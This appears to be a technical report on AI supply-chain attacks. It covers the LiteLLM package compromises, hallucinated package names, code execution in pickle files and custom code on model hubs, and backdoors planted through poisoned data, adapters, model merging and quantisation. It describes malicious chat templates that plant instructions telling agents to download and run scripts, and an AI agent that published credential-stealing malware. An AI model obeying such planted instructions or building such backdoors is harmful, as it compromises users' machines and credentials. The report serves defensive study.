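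The attacker next targeted the repository that controls releases, to make it take LiteLLM's source code from a lookalike repository under the name "Berri-AI" instead of "BerriAI". The release repository had strict approval rules, and the attacker could not get the change approved with the stolen identities, so they used the owner's token to switch the rules off and made the change directly.

The attacker still had to start a release and get it approved. Normally, an engineer has to start a release and a special account locked to a device in LiteLLM's office has to approve it. Earlier that week, the maintainers had relaxed this rule so that they could publish fixes more often, allowing any engineer to start a release and any other engineer to approve it. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

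| Time on 21 October (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08–11:08 | The attacker overrides the protections and points the pipeline at the lookalike repository |
| 11:39–11:40 | The pipeline publishes LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI |
| 11:46 | The malicious container images appear |
| 11:53–11:54 | The attacker deletes records of the pipeline's runs |
| 12:06 | A researcher at the security company Upwind reports the attack |
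| Shortly before 13:00 | The maintainers learn of the malicious release |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines it |
| 14:20 | The maintainers finish removing the malicious container images |

The package was available for about an hour and three quarters and the container images for more than two and a half hours. It was early morning in California, and the maintainers had to wake the people with access to the container registry.

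The official container was safe in March but carried the malware in October. The maintainers had to remove or redirect general-purpose labels such as "latest" as well as the numbered version, so a server that automatically fetched the newest image during those hours could have received the malicious one. People who stayed on a fixed earlier version avoided both attacks.

LiteLLM acknowledges that its own release pipeline "built, signed and published" the October version, so the valid signature did not reveal the compromise. Comparing the package with the public source code would have worked better, though it takes some knowledge of the project. Singh did this and found an extra line in a build configuration file that copied a folder of malicious files into the finished package. Neither the line nor the folder appears in LiteLLM's public source. Four other files also differed from the source,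 but those edits were harmless and appear in earlier genuine releases, so a simple check for any mismatch would have flagged them too.

On the day of the attack, the maintainers wrote that the attacker had needed to get past "multiple independent security controls". Their later findings make it hard to call these controls independent, because the owner's token led to the engineers' tokens and could switch off the repository's protections. Wang accepts that the owner's token could also have removed the two-person rule. As with the shared steps in the attack tree, a two-person rule gives little protection when one stolen credential can get past both approvals.

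### Ordinary thieves and AI projects

Hardly anything in the March attack was specific to AI. Akamai notes that the malicious code was the same credential stealer that TeamPCP had used against Trivy. It looked for secrets that almost any software company has. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign from Trivy to packages on npm, then to KICS, a scanner from the security company Checkmarx, and then to LiteLLM. On 27 March the campaign reached the package of Telnyx, a communications company.

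According to PyPI, attackers keep such a campaign going by compromising a widely used package so that it steals credentials from the machines that install it. Some of those machines belong to developers who publish their own packages, and their credentials let the attackers compromise the next project. Scanners are especially useful first targets for attackers because they run inside other people's release pipelines, often close to the publishing credentials. A team that adds a security tool to its pipeline therefore has another component to trust.

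According to PyPI's later analysis, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a popular package for recognising objects in images, in December 2024. They gave a branch a name containing commands, which the project's release pipeline then executed. The resulting versions mined cryptocurrency on victims' computers, a purpose that isn't specific to AI.

In May 2026, a campaign known as Mini Shai-Hulud produced malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages. One of the PyPI packages was version 2.4.6 of mistralai, Mistral's Python library for calling its models. The malicious code ran only when a program imported the library. LiteLLM told its users that its gateway was not affected because it sends requests to Mistral directly and never installs mistralai. The campaign probably did not target AI companies in particular, since it hit so many packages.

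However, attackers do seem to value what AI projects hold. The October stealer collected tokens for AI tools and the model providers' keys from LiteLLM's database, along with the usual SSH keys and browser passwords. The attacker had also concentrated on keys for commercial models while inside LiteLLM's internal systems. These keys can be used or resold at once, whereas a thief has to find someone who wants stolen company documents.

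Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the cloud security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the October package. Within about four and a half hours of its release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Wiz compares this with "LLMjacking", a known type of fraud in which criminals run AI services on other people's accounts and leave the account holders with the bill.

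This is better evidence of motive than the choice of target, because LiteLLM, with 15 to 20 million installs a week, would attract credential thieves even if it had nothing to do with AI. By late October no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach, so the extent of the fraud is unknown. No one had publicly identified the October attacker either. Australian police had charged two men alleged to belong to TeamPCP, but public reports link that group only to the March campaign.

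For the engineering firm in the worked example, the October package would have followed route A of the attack tree, in which a malicious package runs inside the gateway and reads its keys. The separate encryption key protects a stolen copy of the database, but it helps much less against code running inside the gateway, because the gateway must decrypt the keys to use them.

### Attacks on names

The LiteLLM attacks used new versions of an existing package, but PyPI says that most malware on its site arrives in newly created packages. PyPI gets 700 to 800 new projects a day and relies partly on outside researchers to find the malicious ones. These packages start with no users, and attackers often attract some by choosing a misleading name.

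The simplest method is to register a name that differs from a popular package's by a letter or a hyphen and wait for somebody to mistype the popular name. The lookalike repository in October used the same kind of resemblance to disguise a change to the release settings. No user had to type its name, but anyone glancing at the altered settings could easily have overlooked one hyphen.

Dependency confusion requires no mistake by the person installing the software. Many organisations keep some packages in a private index, under names that nobody has registered in the public one. If an attacker registers one of those names publicly, a package installer that searches both indexes may choose the attacker's package, for example because it has a higher version number or because the installer gives the public index priority.

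The fake torchtriton package worked in this way. It affected people who installed PyTorch's nightly version, a daily build with the latest changes, on Linux between 25 and 30 December 2022. They had typed the correct command, following PyTorch's instructions. The maintainers then renamed the dependency and registered a placeholder on PyPI, which closed the gap for that one package. A company with 200 internal packages would have to protect every one of their names, unless it configures its installer to look for them only in its own index.

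Coding models also give attackers names to register, because they sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, with names that sound right. If an attacker has registered the name, a developer who follows the model's advice installs the attacker's code. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) had 16 models produce 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code and checked the recommended packages against the public registries. On average, 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented 205,474 different names in all.

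An attacker can't register every package name a model might invent, so it matters whether the same names recur. Spracklen and colleagues took prompts that had led to invented packages and ran each ten more times. Of the invented names, 43% recurred in all ten runs and 39% in none. An attacker could therefore ask a popular model common programming questions, note which false names it repeats, and register those.

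The experiment probably undercounts invented packages, because the comparison with the registry would have counted an invented name as real if somebody had already registered it. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages should not be applied to current coding agents, which can look up a package before they install it. The lookup helps only if the agent checks more than whether the name exists, because an attacker may have registered it. The percentages also do not measure attacks, which succeed only if an attacker has registered the name and somebody installs the package without noticing.

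An AI agent that can write code and propose changes to a project could submit malicious code on its own. Threat models for open-source components therefore need to count AI agents as possible malicious contributors, even when no human attacker has targeted the project.

### Attacks that nobody reports

Both LiteLLM cases became public because the attackers acted conspicuously. In March the malicious code crashed a user's computer. In October the attacker had owner-level access for 11 days, and the maintainers discovered the intrusion only after the malicious release appeared. If the attacker had copied the keys for commercial models and left without publishing a release, there might have been no incident report. An attacker who wants one company's secrets also has good reason to avoid a package that infects thousands of others, so published cases probably overrepresent large and careless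 attacks.

The reports depend on what the maintainers could reconstruct. The maintainers have the best access to the logs, but the October attacker deleted some of those, and the maintainers later withdrew parts of what they had written on the first day. They also have some incentive to describe an attack as short or difficult. The March figure of 40 minutes may be an innocent mistake, but it shows why a second source, such as the registry's data, is useful.

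Case reports are even less suited to estimating rates. The worked example assumed that each of 200 packages had one chance in 10,000 of turning malicious in a given year. Attackers compromised LiteLLM twice in seven months, but this doesn't prove that the assumption was too low, since LiteLLM appears here only because of those attacks. A fair estimate would require choosing packages in advance and counting how many were compromised over the following year, and it would still miss compromises that nobody noticed.

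## Scans of public model hubs and files that run code on loading

Researchers can scan every public model on a hub, including those that have never caused trouble, so scans can come closer to a proper count of attacks than case reports do. Published totals still range from five to 352,000, mostly because people have counted different things.

### How a saved model can call functions

In a Python program, a model is an object made of other objects, such as tables of numbers, settings and the classes that use them. Python's pickle module saves the model as a series of instructions for rebuilding it. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes what happens when Python loads the file. A small interpreter follows the instructions in order and keeps intermediate results on a stack. Many instructions just create a value, such as a number or a piece of text. One kind imports a Python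 function or class by name and puts it on the stack. Another calls that function or class with arguments stored in the file and puts the result on the stack. When the instructions end, the object on top of the stack is the loaded model.

These function calls have a legitimate purpose. A library's developers may want a particular function to rebuild a table of weights, perhaps by reading it from a separate file. Pickle lets them specify the function, records its name and arguments when saving, and calls it when loading. But the format doesn't limit which functions a file may name. An attacker can write a file that names Python's function for running operating-system commands, and Python will call it. The command runs while Python is still rebuilding the model, so inspecting the finished object is too late to prevent the attack. Researchers have publicised the danger since 2011.

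Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in September 2022, has no instructions of this kind. Each file has a header that lists the name, number type, shape and position of each table, followed by the numbers, which the loader copies into memory. Düzgün notes in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026) that the loader also rejects a file that the listed tables don't fill exactly, so nobody can append a program to the end. The drawback is that the code for the model's architecture has to come from somewhere else, because the file holds only weights.

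Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) rated 15 model formats in *Models Are Codes* by whether they can run code. Pickle and four similar Python formats can run arbitrary code. For six others, including safetensors, they knew of no way to inject code. The remaining four, from the TensorFlow and Keras machine-learning libraries, can run arbitrary code in some circumstances. Keras, for example, has "Lambda layers", which let a developer put a Python function inside a model. Newer versions have a safe mode that blocks such code, but Smith and Ingram warn that Keras still uses its old, unsafe loading code for older files.

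Zhao and colleagues also put GGUF, a popular format for running language models on personal computers, in the safe group, but JFrog (2025) lists it among the formats that can run code while the model is answering requests. They probably disagree because a GGUF file contains a text template, and what the template can do depends on the program that fills it in.

### Code published beside the weights

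New model designs often need new code. For example, if researchers invent a different way of representing word order, existing libraries can't run their weights correctly, so the researchers publish Python files in the same repository. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) explains how these files run. A user gives the `transformers` library the name of a repository and, if the model needs custom code, has to turn on the `trust_remote_code` option. The library then downloads the Python files and runs them with the same access to the machine as any other program the user starts, even if the weights are stored as safetensors.

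Siddiq and colleagues searched five model hubs for repositories with custom code that runs on loading. They found it in 36,697 of 2,107,935 repositories on Hugging Face (1.74%), 3.20% on OpenCSG, 4.65% on ModelScope, and all 42 repositories on the two smallest hubs. The researchers identified most of these repositories by a tag or by typical file names, so some may contain code that loading does not require. The repositories they found include important models such as DeepSeek-R1, which they show a user loading with the option to run custom code turned on.

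They also read 612 online discussions of the option and found that many developers misunderstood it. Some thought it only let the library read descriptive information about the model. Others confused it with fixing the revision, the equivalent of pinning a package to one version. Without a fixed revision, the permission also covers whatever the account publishes later, including anything an attacker uploads using the owner's stolen password.

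### Configuration files and chat templates

ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a configuration-file attack that JFrog discovered in November 2026. An AI agent published what looked like a fine-tuned Llama model, with a configuration file that directed the loader to the attacker's Python files. If the user had turned on `trust_remote_code`, those files stole credentials before the loader read any weights.

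The agent's own machine was the first to run the code, fourteen seconds after the upload, and the stolen data exposed the agent's API key and database password. Five hours later, the same account published a model with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

Requiring the user's permission is supposed to prevent such attacks, but loading software doesn't always enforce this requirement, as the vLLM flaw described earlier showed. *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, June 2026) reported another flaw that let malicious models run code.

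A chat template is a small program that arranges a conversation into the exact text a language model receives. GGUF stores the template inside the model file, while safetensors models usually have it in a separate text file that the format's safeguards don't cover. Düzgün found two campaigns that used chat templates. In one, the template inserted a false system instruction when the user's message contained a certain phrase. The instruction was for any agent with command-line access to download and run a script. In the other, the template added an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command. A user who copied and ran the command would start a Windows remote-control program stored in the GGUF file.

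Neither template ran code directly. An agent or a person had to run it, so a scanner that looks only for code that runs on loading would find nothing to flag.

### Three different counts

Many headlines about "malicious models" mix files that could run code, files that a scanner has flagged, and files that somebody has shown to be malicious. An early scan by Protect AI, a company that makes model scanners, counted files of the first kind. It found that 3,354 of more than 400,000 Hugging Face models used functions that could run arbitrary code, either on loading or later. Hugging Face's own scans had not marked 1,347 of these as unsafe, but some of them may have been harmless.

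Siddiq and colleagues show that a flag from an analysis tool can be weak evidence of a problem. They ran four such tools on the custom code from Hugging Face, and each flagged between 4.6% and 7.7% of the repositories. For one tool, 78% of the findings were `assert` statements, which programmers routinely use to check their assumptions. Another tool searches for known signs of malware, but 83% of its matches were for a 3D graphics file format. They also ran four scanners made to detect malware or unsafe model files, and these found nothing in the code that runs on loading. This is limited evidence that the code is safe, because those scanners mainly examine model files and check the Python code beside them less thoroughly.

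The third group is much smaller. In February 2024, researchers at JFrog reported finding about 100 Hugging Face models that matched known exploits. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, 95% of these were PyTorch models, and about a fifth opened a reverse shell, a connection that could let an attacker control the machine remotely. Other security researchers may have uploaded some of the models as tests.

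Later that year, Zhao and colleagues ran their own scanner for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face at the financial technology company Ant Group. The scanner extracted the code from each file and traced what it would do. They found 91 malicious models among 705,000, about 1.3 in every 10,000, and nine malicious scripts among 176,000 datasets. At the time, Hugging Face's dataset library ran a dataset's loading script by default, so a team could be attacked before it had chosen a model.

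The largest published total shrinks considerably when these groups are separated. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by 1 April 2025 the company had examined 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, or about seven per affected model. Protect AI flags the ability to run code regardless of intent, so most of these models may be harmless.

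A month earlier, JFrog had checked a similar group, the models that Hugging Face's pickle scanning had marked unsafe, and judged more than 96% of them to be false alarms. If the same proportion applied to Protect AI's 51,700 models, fewer than 2,100 would not be false alarms. JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026) reports 495 Hugging Face models with live payloads, such as code that steals credentials, or one for every 711 issues Protect AI reported.

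The 2,100 figure is only a rough guide, because Protect AI's total includes formats other than pickle. JFrog also sells a rival scanner and used its own methods to decide which alarms were false. Even the 495 may include demonstrations, since JFrog has described as malicious a model that only opened the Windows calculator to prove it could run a command.

Protect AI defends its broad definition by pointing out that attackers can make harmful code look innocent. This is a sensible reason for a company choosing a single model to reject any file that can run code. But a hub that applies the same rule for all its users soon shows so many warnings that they learn to ignore them. JFrog counted more than 28,000 models marked "suspicious", including a legitimate one with 3 million downloads a month.

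By contrast, the most recent scan involves few malicious models but many supposed victims. On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models, which made up the two template campaigns. Faisal (2026) adds in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that 226,310 of the repositories contained GGUF files, so about one in 45,000 of these was malicious. This doesn't contradict JFrog's 495, because the five are all in one format.

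The "2400+ victims" in Düzgün's title are 2,428 downloads, and Düzgün acknowledges that they represent at most 2,428 people. The number of infected machines is probably much lower. The larger campaign's models were uploaded on 22 and 24 November, but the harmful instruction was not added to their templates until 26 November. Earlier downloads contained the Windows program but nothing to start it, and later users still had to run the command themselves. Hugging Face has since disabled the five models, but Faisal reports that a copy of one was still available on Ollama, another site for downloading models.

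### How well scanners and safe loaders work

Kellas and colleagues tested two scanners and two safe loaders on 252 harmless pickle models and 84 malicious ones. The first scanner, ModelScan, searches a file for functions on a forbidden list. The second, ModelTracer, loads the model and monitors it for certain dangerous operations. PyTorch's "weights-only" loader, on by default since version 2.6, allows only functions on a fixed list. PickleBall, the researchers' own loader, analyses the source code of the library that produced a model to determine which functions a genuine model needs, and blocks all others.

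| Tool | Malicious models caught | Malicious models missed | Harmless models wrongly flagged or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 (89.3%) | 9 (10.7%) | 16 (6.3%) |
| ModelTracer | 44 (52.4%) | 40 (47.6%) | 0 |
| PyTorch weights-only loader | 84 (100%) | 0 | 95 (37.7%) |
| PickleBall | 84 (100%) | 0 | 51 (20.2%) |

The scanners missed malicious files because no list of forbidden functions is complete. A list of permitted functions avoids this problem but blocks harmless models that use unusual functions. All 95 models that PyTorch's loader wrongly blocked came from four of the 16 libraries in the test, including two versions of the image-recognition software YOLO, so a team using only the other 12 would not have been affected. In a wider sample of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, 15.4% had at least one model that the loader would reject.

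People turn off a safe loader when it blocks too much. The developers of flair, a library for analysing text, disabled PyTorch's restriction so their models would load, which left users dependent on scanners. PickleBall loaded 17 of the 18 flair models in the test, but only 15 of the 51 from the newer version of YOLO.

The perfect scores for blocking malware are weak evidence about undiscovered malware, because earlier scanners had already found 82 of the 84 malicious models. Kellas and colleagues also accept that an attacker might do harm by combining permitted functions, though they knew of no such attack.

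False alarms matter more on a real hub than in the test because malicious models are rarer there. Suppose a hub holds 100,000 pickle models, ten of them malicious. At the rates in the table, ModelScan would catch about nine of the ten and wrongly flag about 6,350 harmless models, so only about one warning in 700 would be correct. JFrog's 96% figure suggests that the actual proportion of correct warnings on Hugging Face was higher, at up to one in 25. Scanners also miss malicious models. JFrog found 25 that no other scanner on the hub had identified, according to DEVOPSdigest's *JFrog Integrates with Hugging Face*.

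Most other hubs offer less protection than Hugging Face. Siddiq and colleagues compared five hubs in October 2025 and found that only Hugging Face documented automatic malware scanning. OpenMMLab had people review each contribution, and PyTorch Hub asked users whether they trusted a repository. None of the five ran custom code in full isolation.

Safe loaders can also have flaws. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports vulnerabilities in the loading code of Keras and Skops, another library for saving and sharing models. Protect AI describes a Keras flaw that let a model run code despite the library's security features. A team that relies on a safe mode therefore has to keep the library up to date.

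### Abandoned names

Programs usually identify a model by its account name and repository name. If a respected organisation deletes or renames its account, tutorials and scripts may still contain the old name. An attacker who registers the old name can supply files to everyone who runs those scripts. Zhao and colleagues call this "AI Jacking" and note that it works for datasets as well as models.

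Unlike in attacks that use misspelt package names, the victim makes no typing mistake, and the download may have worked properly for years. Pinning the download to a specific revision also helps here, because the attacker's new repository won't contain that revision, so the download should fail instead of quietly delivering different files. A malware scan gives much less protection, because the attacker can replace the model with one that contains no hostile code but gives wrong answers.

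### How far safetensors has closed the gap

Safetensors prevents the weights file itself from running code, but only for people who use the format. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. About 44.9% still contained a pickle file, and 21% offered the model only as pickle. Of the 100 most downloaded, 29 were pickle-only.

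Repositories with pickle files had more than 2.1 billion downloads a month, but this figure exaggerates the exposure. About 1.7 billion of those downloads were from repositories that also offered safetensors, and many of the people who used them may never have opened the pickle file. Pickle-only repositories had more than 400 million downloads a month, and the number was rising.

The change has gone further for large language models. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek released Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 as safetensors. Kellas and colleagues still found that other people had added pickle files to adapted versions of all three. A company that chooses a base model released as safetensors may therefore still download a pickle file that can run code on loading if it uses someone else's fine-tuned copy.

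A company that accepts only safetensors and refuses custom code blocks both main routes described here. It gives up fairly little, since under 2% of Hugging Face repositories contain custom loading code, although these include some of the newest designs. It is still exposed to harmful chat templates, flaws in the loading software and weights that cause bad model behaviour without running any code. If it needs an older model that exists only as pickle, it can convert the file to safetensors, but this usually requires loading the pickle first, which should be done on an isolated machine with no credentials.

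## Experiments that plant behaviour in data, weights and converted models

A model file that contains only numbers cannot run code, but the numbers still determine how the model behaves. Since 2017 researchers have planted hidden behaviour in models through the training data, the weights, the conversion to a smaller format and the chat template that comes with the model.

### What counts as a backdoor

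Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. To plant a backdoor, an attacker gets the training process to minimise the sum of two losses:

```
mean of loss(f(x), y)  +  λ × mean of loss(f(G(x)), t)
```

Here x is an ordinary input, f(x) is the model's output and y is the correct output. G(x) is the same input with the trigger added, and t is the output the attacker wants. The first term is the ordinary loss, which keeps the model useful. The second trains the model to produce t when the trigger is present, and the multiplier λ sets its weight relative to the first.

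An attacker who runs the training can choose λ directly. One who can only slip examples into another organisation's dataset can influence λ through the number of poisoned examples. If the dataset has n clean examples and k poisoned ones, all weighted equally, then λ = k/n. This suggests that a few poisoned examples should have little effect in a large enough dataset.

Researchers judge a backdoor by two measures. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model handles correctly. Attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the attacker's output. An attacker wants both to be high.

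*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) shows why an ordinary accuracy test misses a backdoor. Lelle trained adapters for a small language model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, to label prompts as harmless or as prompt injections. The clean training set had 546 examples. For one adapter, Lelle added 25 injections that began with a reference to a certain internet standard and were labelled "harmless". The test set had 116 prompts, 60 of them injections.

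| Adapter | Ordinary test prompts labelled correctly | Injections labelled harmless when the trigger is added |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 111 of 116 (95.7%) | 1 of 60 (1.7%) |
| Trained with 25 poisoned examples | 111 of 116 (95.7%) | 60 of 60 (100%) |

The two adapters get the same score on the ordinary test because none of its prompts contain the trigger. If one prompt had contained it, accuracy would have fallen by less than one percentage point, and the scores of Lelle's adapters varied by more than that.

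### Poisoned training data

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider with no access to a developer's systems could get poisoned data into a training set. The first exploits the fact that some large image datasets are lists of web addresses from which each user downloads the images. When a listed domain expires, anyone can buy it and put different images at the same addresses. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of a dataset of 400 million images, or about 40,000 images. The second is to edit Wikipedia, where they estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text that goes into training sets.

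Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied how much poisoned data it takes to plant a behaviour in a language model. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, reports a joint experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of training text per weight, so the larger models received more text. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing normal text followed by a fixed trigger string and then random tokens.

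With 250 documents, models of every size tested learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The trigger raised perplexity, which measures how unpredictable text is, by more than 200. An increase of 50 already means noticeably worse text. The attack failed with 100 documents.

The poisoned documents had an average of 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them made up 420,000 tokens. Their share of the training data was:

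- 420,000 ÷ 12 billion ≈ 0.0035% for the smallest model
- 420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016% for the largest, or one token in about 619,000

The poisoned share was over 20 times smaller for the largest model, yet the attack worked about equally well. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which for the largest model would be about 155,000 documents of this length. Adding clean data probably doesn't dilute the attack because ordinary text does not contain the trigger, so it does little to contradict what the model has learned about it. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples.

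An attacker in this scenario only has to publish text that a developer will collect. However, the researchers put their documents directly into the training data, so they did not test whether a developer's filters would have removed pages full of random tokens. They also did not test whether the backdoor survives the instruction and safety training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they taught a model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this behaviour, and the rate depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. They left detection to future work.

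The same pattern held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. This attacker needs access to the fine-tuning data, and might get it by working for a contractor that supplies the data. Most practitioners in the survey by Grosse and colleagues said outsiders had no such access.

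### Backdoored weights and adapters

An attacker can also publish a model that already contains a backdoor. In the classic demonstration, BadNets (2017), Gu and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognise road signs. According to Smith and Ingram, it mistook a stop sign with a yellow square on it for a speed limit sign.

Adapters are convenient for attackers because they are small, take little compute to train and are widely shared. In Lelle's experiments, the attacker controls the adapter's training but cannot change the base model. The trigger worked 31% of the time on average with 15 poisoned examples and 73% with 20. On a larger base model, Qwen 2.5 7B, it worked 58% of the time with five examples and almost every time with 15.

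The attacker did not fully control what the model learned as the trigger. The smaller Qwen adapter reacted to references to any internet standard in the same series, but much less to similar references to other organisations' standards. An adapter for Llama 3.2 1B reacted to almost any prompt that began with "per", the first word of the planted reference. Such a common trigger makes an attack easier to discover by accident, but a tester can't assume that an adapter will react to every prompt that resembles its trigger.

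Lelle tried two detection methods. One runs the adapter with a range of test phrases and looks for unusual changes in its answers. It separated clean and poisoned adapters perfectly when some phrases resembled the trigger. When none did, it still caught 83–87% of the poisoned adapters without a false alarm. The other method looks for unusual patterns in the weights without running the model. It was also perfect on the 1.5B model, but on the 7B model its score fell to 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

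In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) summarised each adapter's weights in 20 numbers, which mainly measure how far its changes to the base model are concentrated in a few directions. This can help reveal a backdoor because a simple trigger needs only a narrow change, while training a broad skill tends to spread changes across more directions. They trained a separate detector for each of three model families and tested each on 50 harmless and 50 poisoned adapters. All three classified every adapter correctly.

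This result is encouraging, but the test adapters contained the same two kinds of trigger as the training examples, and the researchers assumed that the attacker was not trying to fool the detector. Fifty harmless adapters are also too few to establish a low false alarm rate. A detector with a true rate of 5% would still raise no false alarms in about one such test in 13. As with scanners for hostile code, even a low rate would mean many false alarms on a large hub.

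An attacker can also reuse a backdoor without retraining it for each task. *LoRATK* (2024) combined a harmless adapter for programming with a backdoored one for mathematics. The combined adapter kept both skills and inserted the attacker's content in 90% of cases. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the backdoor can avoid damaging the useful adapter because each changes a different type of layer, so they barely interfere. In its results, adding the backdoor changed accuracy on the useful task by about one percentage point or less.

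### Merging models

Merging combines the changes that fine-tuning made to a shared base model. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.56 in model A and 0.48 in model B. The changes are +0.06 and −0.02, which average +0.02, so the merged weight is 0.52. Real methods may also drop small changes or resolve conflicts between the two models' changes.

*Merge Hijacking* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can design a backdoor that survives model merging, even though the other models do not contain it and could be expected to dilute it. The attacker publishes a single malicious model, and when someone merges it with others, the backdoor passes to the merged model. The backdoor also resisted fine-pruning, a defence that removes little-used parts of a model and then trains it further, and two defences that operate while the model is running.

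The opposite design, a backdoor that does nothing until someone merges the model, is harder to catch. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built such backdoors in *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models*, using a training objective with four parts. The published model must refuse harmful requests both with and without the trigger, and the merged model must refuse them without the trigger but answer them with it.

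Chen and colleagues compare this to placing the published model just inside the edge of a safe region, so that the change in its weights during merging pushes it out. The attacker does not know which models the victim will use in the merge, so the training simulates many possible changes, including ones that make the backdoor especially hard to activate.

The experiments covered models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and three merging methods. The published models answered none of the 120 harmful test requests, even with the trigger. After merging, they answered about 86–96% of the requests that contained the trigger. The attacker needed full control over the fine-tuning of one model, and the victim had to merge it with models derived from the same base.

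The test also showed how much a backdoor's survival depends on its design. When Chen and colleagues adapted Yuan's attack to this task, the trigger worked 48% of the time in the Llama model alone, but only 5–25% of the time after they merged that model with two others. Merging can therefore defend against one backdoor and activate another.

A detector that compares a model's responses to ordinary and triggered inputs scored between 0.50 and 0.57 on the published models, which is close to guessing. Those models responded safely to the trigger, so there was little misbehaviour to find. On the merged models, the detector scored between 0.94 and 1.00. Without the trigger, the merged Qwen models answered no harmful requests, but the merged Llama models answered 8–18%, compared with 2.5% after a harmless merge, so an ordinary safety test of the Llama models might have raised suspicion.

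*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) presents another attack on the safety of merged models, and notes that triggers give defenders something recognisable to look for. Testing the parent models separately can miss the problem completely, so the merged model itself needs to be tested.

### Models that misbehave after quantisation

Quantisation rounds each weight to one of a limited set of values, so different weights can become identical. Suppose the permitted values are multiples of 0.1 and a simple model misbehaves when the sum of three weights exceeds 0.85. With each weight at 0.30, the sum is 0.90 and the model misbehaves. An attacker lowers each weight to 0.26, so the sum falls to 0.78 and the model passes its tests. Quantisation then rounds each weight back to 0.30, and the bad behaviour returns.

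An attacker first trains a model to misbehave, then trains the behaviour away at full precision while keeping the weights close enough to their old values that most still round the same way during conversion. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), a model attacked this way wrote secure code 82.6% of the time at full precision, but less than 3% of the time after conversion to a simple 8-bit format.

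Many people run models in GGUF formats, which use a more complicated method. The converter sets the rounding scale for each block of weights from all the weights in that block, so the attacker can't calculate exactly how far each weight may move. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) found that a good estimate was enough. They attacked nine GGUF formats to make a model write insecure code, refuse reasonable requests or mention McDonald's. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B.

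| Version of the model | Secure code | Reasonable requests refused | Answers that mention McDonald's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, full precision | 71.5% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Attack on one 4-bit format, full precision | 99.9% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| The same attack after 4-bit conversion | 20.0% | 24.2% | 86.9% |
| Attack on all nine formats, full precision | 100.0% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| The same attack after 4-bit conversion | 36.1% | 23.4% | 77.1% |
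| The same attack after 6-bit conversion | 30.8% | 23.5% | 55.9% |

At full precision, the attacked model wrote secure code more often than the original, so a team choosing between them by security score would have picked the attacked one. The converted model still scored about as well on general knowledge, except in the 2-bit format, which damages any model.

The attacker had to control the model's fine-tuning and know which conversion methods people were likely to use, but someone else could do the conversion honestly. The technique partly worked on two other common conversion methods, HQQ and GPTQ. On a smaller model, the share of secure code fell from 88.4% to 13.0% with HQQ and from 96.0% to 42.6% with GPTQ. The McDonald's attack almost completely failed with both. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method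 with a success rate of 86% for unnecessary refusals and 92.4% for inserted advertisements.

Conversion activates these backdoors, so they need no trigger in the user's input. They are easier to detect than most backdoors because testers can observe the behaviour directly in the converted model. The engineering firm's plan to repeat all tests after conversion is therefore a good control, unless the behaviour also requires a secret phrase.

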